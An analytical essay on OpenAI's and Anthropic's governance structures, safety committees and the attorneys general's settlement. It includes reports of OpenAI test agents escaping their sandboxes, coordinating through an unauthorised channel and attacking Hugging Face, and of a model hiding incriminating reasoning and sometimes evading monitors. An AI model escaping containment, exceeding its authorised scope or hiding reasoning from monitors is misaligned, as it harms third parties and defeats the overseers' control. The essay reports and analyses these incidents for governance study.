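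However, mostly the same people sit on both boards. Until July 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all but one also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In July OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of the first year by critics, likewise counts two Foundation-only directors out of eleven. Kolter and Christiano attend the PBC's board meetings as non-voting observers.

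The attorneys general had given the Foundation a year to find the second of these directors. The California memorandum requires a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that an existing director had to give up a seat on the PBC's board. OpenAI recruited a new director instead, so nobody gave up a seat. Even the critics accept that this met the requirement.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". A director who attends the PBC's meetings does know more about the business than one who hears about it afterwards. But the Foundation's main power over the PBC is to replace its directors, and nine of the eleven people with a vote would be voting on their own seats.

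### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company dropped that plan under pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, and the three parties spent months negotiating the conditions of a new one. Bonta and OpenAI signed their memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a largely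 parallel set of conditions the next day.

One condition requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This is stricter than the usual balancing duty in a PBC. But it still allows the race rationale, because a director who believes that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead can approve a risky release while considering only the mission.

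Other conditions of the settlement protect the SSC, which OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024. At first the committee included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI reorganised it that September, with Kolter as chair and without Altman. Under the settlement, the SSC must remain a committee of the Foundation. It reviews safety and security practices in both the development and deployment of models, and it can require the company to reduce a risk. It can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. This last power matters most to someone assessing the committee from outside, because without it the committee could only check that the company had followed its own rules.

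The memorandum also refers to a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee must approve steps other than releases, such as a large training run or a risky internal test.

Kolter may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the PBC's directors receive, including any extra information on safety. But if managers don't tell the directors about a problem, he has no guaranteed way of hearing about it. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty with Altman in 2023.

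Bonta and Jennings gained some ways to enforce all this. OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta's office can meet senior PBC staff every quarter and Foundation directors twice a year. It gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a transaction. Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the two attorneys general wrote in a letter to the board that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices".

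These rights protect the structure better than they protect any particular decision. OpenAI promised that the committee would be able to stop a release, but nobody promised that it would. If the committee approved a reckless launch, an attorney general could argue that the directors had broken the mission-only rule, but would have to prove what they were thinking. The memorandum contains no schedule of fines. Bonta's office also said it relied solely on information that OpenAI had supplied and vouched for.

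California can also enforce SB 53, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Penalties can reach millions of dollars, which is small compared with the revenue from a new model.

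### Who decides a release

OpenAI's policy for dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework, sets High and Critical levels of capability in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and ties them to safeguards. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model under the framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Then Altman, as chief executive, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though the SSC can intervene.

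The person with the most to gain from a launch makes the first judgment about whether it is justified. Most companies work this way, and it need not be a problem if the committee reviews the decision seriously. The best evidence that it does is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back.

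The testimony appears in an audit of OpenAI's compliance by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two AI policy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The campaign had criticized the restructuring and had little reason to flatter the committee, but it marked OpenAI as compliant on this point. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that barely affected their plans.

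OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not reflect the settlement. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it mentions neither the PBC nor the committee's power to stop a deployment. It also specifies no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Violating it exposes OpenAI to penalties, but it covers mainly models released outside the company, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models in internal use.

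### The break-in at Hugging Face

The summer's worst incident came before any release, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke out of their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and around 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own report and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

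OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. As early as May, a team noticed agents from separate sandboxes communicating. On 27 June responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI then took about a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face announced the breach.

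The published chronology attributes these choices to responders and to the company, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC played any part in them or even knew about the earlier sandbox failures. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation, which is a sensible role but a late one. The committee's power to halt a release did not help because no release was under way. Its authority over safety practices in model development might have allowed it to stop the tests in June, if someone had told it about them and it had understood the danger.

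### The pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI suspended any work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored some of it under tighter controls. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements.

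On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

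These pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI will slow down at its own expense, but weak evidence of external judgment. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and named neither the SSC nor any person who had ordered the pauses or approved the restart. The committee may have insisted on all of it. But judging by the posts alone, the company chose its own penalty and decided when it had served it, which is what Walzer distrusted in Weber's suffering leader.

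On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, explained the classification to reporters (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had deactivated an unnamed model that had.

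OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, reserving its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The company had evidence to support the release. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its production safeguards went after off-limits targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

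In the *Safety overview* (2026) published with Astra, OpenAI conceded that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Good test results deserve somewhat less trust if the model has become better at hiding its reasoning.

OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release under the Preparedness Framework. But the framework had no safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI had not promised to revise it until 18 August. The company therefore set the standard and judged that it had met that standard within a few weeks. The attorneys general had given the SSC its power for cases like this one, where the company's rules allow a release but others may reasonably want to wait. OpenAI's safety overview does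 not identify who approved the launch. Under the framework, it would have been Altman or a designated alternative. It is not known whether the committee questioned the decision.

In late September Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters attributed the decision to the company. If the committee pressed for that decision, it is the clearest case so far of the committee using its power. If managers decided alone, they deserve credit, but the decision is not evidence about the committee.

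### Christiano joins the committee

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September, six days after Astra's release. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

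In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI systems could soon automate AI research, that this might produce superintelligent systems within months, and that people would permanently lose control of such systems without better alignment methods. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but warns that these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

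He added that joining the committee was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a sensible position, and it means his presence on the committee should not by itself reassure anyone.

Christiano's appointment gives the SSC a second member who does not sit on the PBC's board and who can follow the technical arguments. *OpenAI Report Card* treats it as closer to a public relations move, because it came amid an uproar over the Hugging Face attack and about six weeks before the deadline. The timing is suggestive, but a company can appoint the right person for mixed reasons. The appointment also deprives the government of some of Christiano's expertise, since the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself in his government job from all matters involving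 OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### The October dismissals

Expertise helps the committee only if information reaches it. The three outside directors of 2023 learned most of what they knew about Altman from people inside the company, and a committee of part-time directors is likely to depend on insiders too. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026 therefore matters for the committee's oversight.

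OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny this and say they believe their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives some details. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an OpenAI computing error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni had worked with senior executives and the board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He said he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

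Three people who help AI whistleblowers wrote the commentary, so it is hardly neutral, and OpenAI could have evidence it cannot publish without revealing more confidential material. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can leak them like anyone else. Still, OpenAI had not publicly supported its accusation when the commentary appeared on 12 October.

Even if OpenAI was entirely right, other researchers have to guess how far they can go in helping an evaluator without losing their jobs, and cautious people will stop well short of that limit. Some of what they keep to themselves would have been useful to the SSC, directly or through the evaluators. In November OpenAI brought in several outside assessors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, which may make the limit clearer.

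### The critics and the legal scholars

Critics rate the arrangement poorly. *OpenAI Report Card* says that on board governance OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It is harsher on safety, citing four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. Not For Private Gain is more careful. It found OpenAI compliant, or presumed it to be, with most of the conditions. But it found OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, because of the Hugging Face attack, and with the duty to give the Foundation resources, because the committee appears to have no staff.

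Both groups stretch the evidence in places. A terrible incident does not prove that directors were thinking about profits, since they may only have been careless. *OpenAI Report Card* also wrongly states that the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The memorandum obliges the PBC to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation may therefore break no promise if it asks for nothing, which is a worse flaw than a breach because an attorney general can take a breach to court.

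Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protections than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants with little control over the business. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told KPBS (2025) when the deal was announced that it was unusual for a minority shareholder to have such oversight, and that he expected the committee to play a "pretty active role".

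However, Aprill thinks that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI governs itself because it has to publish so little. Her view is compatible with most of what the critics write. The settlement improved on OpenAI's first plan, but it still leaves the Foundation weaker than the nonprofit was before 2025, when no second board stood between it and the business.

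The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had tried to do so in 2023 and lost. Kolter's later testimony about delays also weakens Weissman's claim. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave it some support at the same trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, he indicated that it did not, said that research and safety were the PBC's job, and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He may not have meant to describe oversight, since the question was about research, but this is an odd description of the body that is supposed to be able to overrule the PBC on safety.

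### The five conditions

The SSC probably knows a fair amount about models that are close to release, because managers need it to finish its review and it can keep asking questions until it is satisfied. It seems to know much less about what happens between releases, which is when the agents escaped. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had any dedicated staff, and the Foundation had no chief executive as of early September. The committee's few members have other jobs and cannot read the logs of a company that runs thousands of agents at once.

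The committee's members are not equally independent. Kolter and Christiano have no seat on the PBC's board, but D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, whom OpenAI put on the committee in 2024, do have seats. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges that D'Angelo, like Altman, owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Foundation's own shares, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, pay for its charitable work, so the committee makes its own parent poorer if it halts a lucrative release. Under the mission-only rule, directors must ignore this loss.

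The SSC has more standing than the directors had in 2023, but only because of the state attorneys general behind it, Bonta in California and Jennings in Delaware. No one outside the Foundation elects the committee's members. Bonta and Jennings are elected and have a legal duty to the charity's beneficiaries, so the committee can turn to them if it comes into conflict with the company. But the voters of California and Delaware are a small part of humanity, and most of them did not choose an attorney general based on the candidates' views on AI.

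The committee has published no reasons for the delays it requested, and the memorandum does not require it to. The PBC must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, but the company writes that report itself. By early September it had not published the first, which was due within weeks. If the committee published even a page on each of the two delays, other developers would learn what it considers unacceptable.

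The committee can halt releases, and by Kolter's account this power has worked at least twice. Nobody yet knows whether it would survive determined opposition. The Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the PBC's board, can change the committee's authority after giving Bonta advance notice. He could go to court if the board removed this power, which OpenAI promised to preserve, but a subtler change would be harder to fight. The hardest test would be a halt that Altman opposed around the time of OpenAI's planned IPO, which could come in 2027 or sooner. Employees were also waiting for a share sale in 2023, when they threatened to resign over Altman's firing.

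## The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a group of five people outside the company who elect some of its directors. The Trust cannot order the company to hold back a model, as OpenAI's safety committee can, or dismiss the chief executive, but the directors can do both. Its power therefore depends on how many directors it really controls and who can take that control away. Anthropic changed the rules on both points before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the new rules give its founders much more say.

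### The 2023 design

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors may weigh the public's interests against the investors'. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it argued that this was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and the public can do nothing to a director who fails to protect it. Anthropic expected AI to have very large effects on people who have no contract with the company and so no way to bargain with it, and it noted that the law had not caught up. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no stake in the profits.

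Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene only in rare and extreme situations, not in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market. That is close to the judgment that the race rationale requires.

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Most trusts exist for the benefit of particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and this one has the same purpose as the company, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who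 have held enough of its equity for long enough. All three worked on the design as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they know the documents well but are not neutral about them.

This enforcement rule mostly protects against trustees who are too hard on Anthropic, since the company and its investors could take them to court. If the trustees were too soft, the same parties would have to bring the case. An investor who cared about safety might do so, but most would have no reason to object to lenient treatment. At OpenAI, by contrast, two state attorneys general can act for the public if the nonprofit neglects its mission.

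Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, much as the board of a nonprofit hospital does. They have no financial stake in the company, and they serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. Before appointing a new trustee, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they don't need their consent. A drawback of the short terms is that a trustee who annoys the other four can lose the seat within a year.

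The trustees have a contractual right to information, which OpenAI's outside directors don't seem to have had in 2023. They can ask Anthropic for anything reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but they let the company decide first what to withhold. The trustees also have to know what to ask for.

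The Trust's control over the board grew in stages. Its special shares, called Class T, let it elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised, and the Trust was to have its majority within four years in any case. Anthropic thought a young company works best when few people have to agree, and it wanted room to correct mistakes. It called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

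### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) put the company's value at $2.01 trillion when trading opened.

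The founders' control was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a column by a lawyer who compared all seven drafts of the prospectus, found that the first draft left control with the Trust and had no special share for the founders. A later draft added a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most questions that go to stockholders. By the time Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, it had five classes of common stock.

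| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
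| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority decides how the Class F share votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four people can therefore direct more than half of the general votes in a company worth $2 trillion, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes. With seven voters, a deadlock should be rare, but it becomes more likely if one leaves.

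The Class F share carries no vote on the Class T directors, and the Trust's single Class T share carries no vote on general matters. Formally, therefore, the trustees choose most of the board and the founders decide nearly everything else that stockholders vote on.

### The seventh director

Reports differ on how much of the seven-member board the Trust controls. NPR reports that the Trust can appoint four directors, as does Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article. According to an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, which draws on Anthropic's filings, the Trust directly elects three directors. The other shareholders elect three more, but the founders effectively choose these three because they hold 50.1 percent of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can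 appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

These accounts can be reconciled. According to the cover of the prospectus, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. A majority of a seven-member board is four, so NPR and the *Journal* have the right number of Class T seats. But the Trust can fill only three of them by itself, which is apparently why the prospectus uses the word "generally."

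The Trust seems to have had more freedom before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the charter that Anthropic had adopted in September. The charter gave the Trust four board seats, the common shareholders two and the preferred shareholders one, and the post mentions no committee whose consent the Trust needed. The Trust may have faced limits outside the charter, since it appears to be a party to a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published.

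The founders can dominate the nominating committee because Anthropic is a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from several rules that protect outside shareholders, including the rule that independent directors must oversee nominations. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. She is Anthropic's president and board chair, and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

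Reuters attributes the exemption to the Trust's power over the board. If that is right, that same power allows a founder to vet the Trust's nominee. The Legal 500's column instead connects the exemption to the founders' share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that it would be a controlled company from the first day of trading.

The seventh director, whom both sides must accept, could turn out to be the most independent member of the board. Employers and unions often choose arbitrators this way, and the founders apparently cannot remove this director on their own either. But failure to agree on anyone hurts the Trust more than the founders, because an empty seat leaves the Trust with three directors out of six and no majority. A committee that kept rejecting the Trust's nominees would therefore help the founders.

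### A disagreement over a release

Suppose Anthropic intends to release a new model in three weeks. The trustees think it is too dangerous, and Dario Amodei disagrees.

The trustees first have to learn enough about the model to form that opinion. Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major actions, and loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Ordinary sales of access to a new model may not count as either. The trustees could still use their right to request information, or hear about the release from the directors they elected.

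The trustees can then take their objections to Amodei and the board. He might give way, because a public quarrel with the trustees would embarrass a company that has built its reputation on safety. If he doesn't, the trustees cannot veto the release. The Class T share has no vote on general matters, so the trustees can block a decision only through the directors, although the *Journal* article in Bilanz describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* likewise explains that the trustees can change the board, but only the board can dismiss Amodei.

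So the matter goes to the directors, and a majority can order a delay. If the three directors the Trust elected vote for a delay and the three the shareholders elected vote against it, the seventh director decides. A board can meet at short notice, so the trustees could win or lose within days.

Even the three votes from the Trust's own directors are not certain. These directors don't take orders from the trustees. As directors of a PBC, they must balance several interests, and one of them may honestly conclude that the model is safe enough. The trustees could then remove and replace that director. Removal might take a day, but finding a good replacement can take months. One of the Trust's seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October. Trustees with a candidate ready could move much faster, but an ordinary search would outlast most arguments about a launch.

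Replacing directors also helps the trustees only if one of their own three directors doesn't support them. If all three already support them, replacing those directors would not change any votes. The trustees would need to replace the seventh director, and the nominating committee can refuse. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar point in the Associated Press article. He says trustees who disagree with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and "they may not be able ...".

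The outcome is less clear if the seventh seat is empty and the board splits three to three. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Anthropic had to amend the charter again for the listing, and it is uncertain whether this rule survived. The rule may not matter much for a release if managers already have the authority to launch, because a tied vote to stop them fails and they can go ahead. If the launch needed the board's approval, Amodei could cast the deciding vote. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest.

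The trustees can therefore stop the release if they persuade either Amodei or the seventh director, whom the founders' committee must have approved. This power is real, since a cautious seventh director could side with them, but it is much weaker than the control a board majority normally gives. Even if the trustees won, the founders would have one more option.

### Who can end the Trust

Anthropic always intended for someone to be able to overrule the trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, in 2023 the trustees could make major changes to the Trust by agreement with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make major changes without the trustees. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and the required supermajority rose as the Trust gained power.

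There is a good argument for a failsafe, since the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters, and someone would need a way to remove them if they became foolish or corrupt. But Anthropic gave this emergency power to its investors, who have the most to lose when a cautious Trust delays a product. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

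A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that changing the charter's provisions on the Trust required both a special threshold of stockholder votes and the agreement of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of seven, that would be six directors, so the three the Trust elects could together block a change. The post treated this as mildly good news, but its main concerns remained. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust, and converting the Trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any power to end the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

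Investors still appeared to control the failsafe in June 2026. Fortune (2026), reporting on an academic paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, wrote that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. The paper nonetheless rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's.

Under the new rule at the listing, dissolving the Trust takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. NPR mentions no separate route for a supermajority of investors, which suggests that this rule replaced the old one.

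The employees' role is harder to work out. One of the main conclusions of *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over a safety decision the founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees and neutralize their control. Neither description fits NPR's summary of the rule perfectly. If the founders' 50.1 percent counted toward the shareholder majority, they would not need the employees. If only ordinary shares counted, the employees' support probably would not be enough. NPR estimates the employees' combined equity at $232 billion and each founder's at more than $20 billion, together roughly a fifth of the company's opening value.

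The most likely explanation is that Class E, the employees' special class, carries extra votes on this question. The cover of the prospectus says only that Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters". Extra votes would also explain why Class E and Class F end together, which IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. This is an inference, but Tallarita, Mowshowitz and NPR all agree that the founders can get rid of the Trust if they are united and enough other holders support them.

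The new rule makes the Trust safer in one way, because outside investors who want faster releases can no longer dissolve it without the consent of every founder. A chief executive who wanted to dissolve it over a particular model would have to convince the six other founders, several of whom have spent years working on AI safety.

But the founders include the executives whom the trustees are supposed to judge. Under the old failsafe, investors could remove the trustees. Now the executives can, if they agree among themselves and win the shareholder vote. They are also unlikely to disagree with one another in a crisis, since they left OpenAI together, have stayed together and include a brother and sister. Anthropic's founders cannot quite set their own penalty, as Weber's suffering leader does, but they can dismiss the trustees who might penalize them.

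Shareholders may never need to use their power to dissolve the Trust. A vote takes weeks to arrange, so it would come too late to affect many disputes over a release, and dissolving the Trust during an argument over safety would look terrible. But the trustees know the power exists and may avoid some disputes because of it, which would be hard for outsiders to notice.

These powers would be easier to assess if the trust agreement were public. Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Journal* reported that the terms governing the Trust were undisclosed. The prospectus revealed a good deal about the shares and the board, but it's not clear that the agreement was published with it, and the reporting on the listing relies on Anthropic's own description of the arrangements. Loops had asked the company to publish both the trust agreement and the voting agreement, reasonably arguing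 that the public has an interest in knowing who controls very capable AI.

### Pressure from the share price

The listing may also make trustees and directors less willing to use their powers. Tallarita expects the share price to react when Anthropic makes a decision that helps safety but hurts profits, which will give investors a reason to press the company. Investors can't do much with their votes, because the founders can outvote them and the Trust elects its own directors, but they can sell, which lowers the value of everyone else's shares.

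Employees will feel this most. Anthropic has about 5,300 of them, so by NPR's estimate their holdings average nearly $44 million each, and they could sell up to 10 percent on the first day of trading. Many will have much less than the average, but still a very large sum. They could resist by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and also through their votes if they have a say in the Trust's survival.

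Money is probably a weaker motive for the founders, who have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But they may still accept the race rationale, and so believe that trustees who insist on a delay are making the world more dangerous.

Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation, gives its directors good protection if they choose caution. Gadinis contrasts this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have broken their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take other things into account. Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission, which makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were misled. But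 none of this obliges the directors to be cautious, and the Trust was supposed to fill that gap.

Gadinis sees another benefit in the listing. A public company has to answer many more questions, partly because securities law requires it and partly because it wants investors' trust, and he thinks this could be as powerful as anything in the corporate structure. It should help the trustees and everyone else learn more. But investors ask about risks to their investment, which overlap only partly with risks to the public. For example, a fund that plans to sell next spring might care little about a model that could hurt people in other countries in five years.

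Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, interviewed Tallarita about the prospectus for a podcast episode, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). According to its description, they discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. By that standard, a promise that the founders can cancel together is fairly weak, though it is stronger than one the chief executive can cancel alone, which is what most companies offer.

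### After the founders

The Trust could become more powerful if enough founders leave. The Class F share has no fixed expiry date, but according to IBTimes Australia, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment, about a year and a half after the fifth founder has left. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1 percent, so if only three were left and the majority rule stayed the same, two people could direct it.

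Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Reuters reports that the board would then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, so that shareholders could not replace everyone at once. This traditional defense against hostile takeovers might also slow the trustees if the same terms applied to the directors they elect.

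Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust disappears. If the Trust's Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. As when Anthropic started in 2021, they would be permitted to protect the public, but no one except shareholders could hold them to it.

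## What Anthropic's Trust has done with its powers

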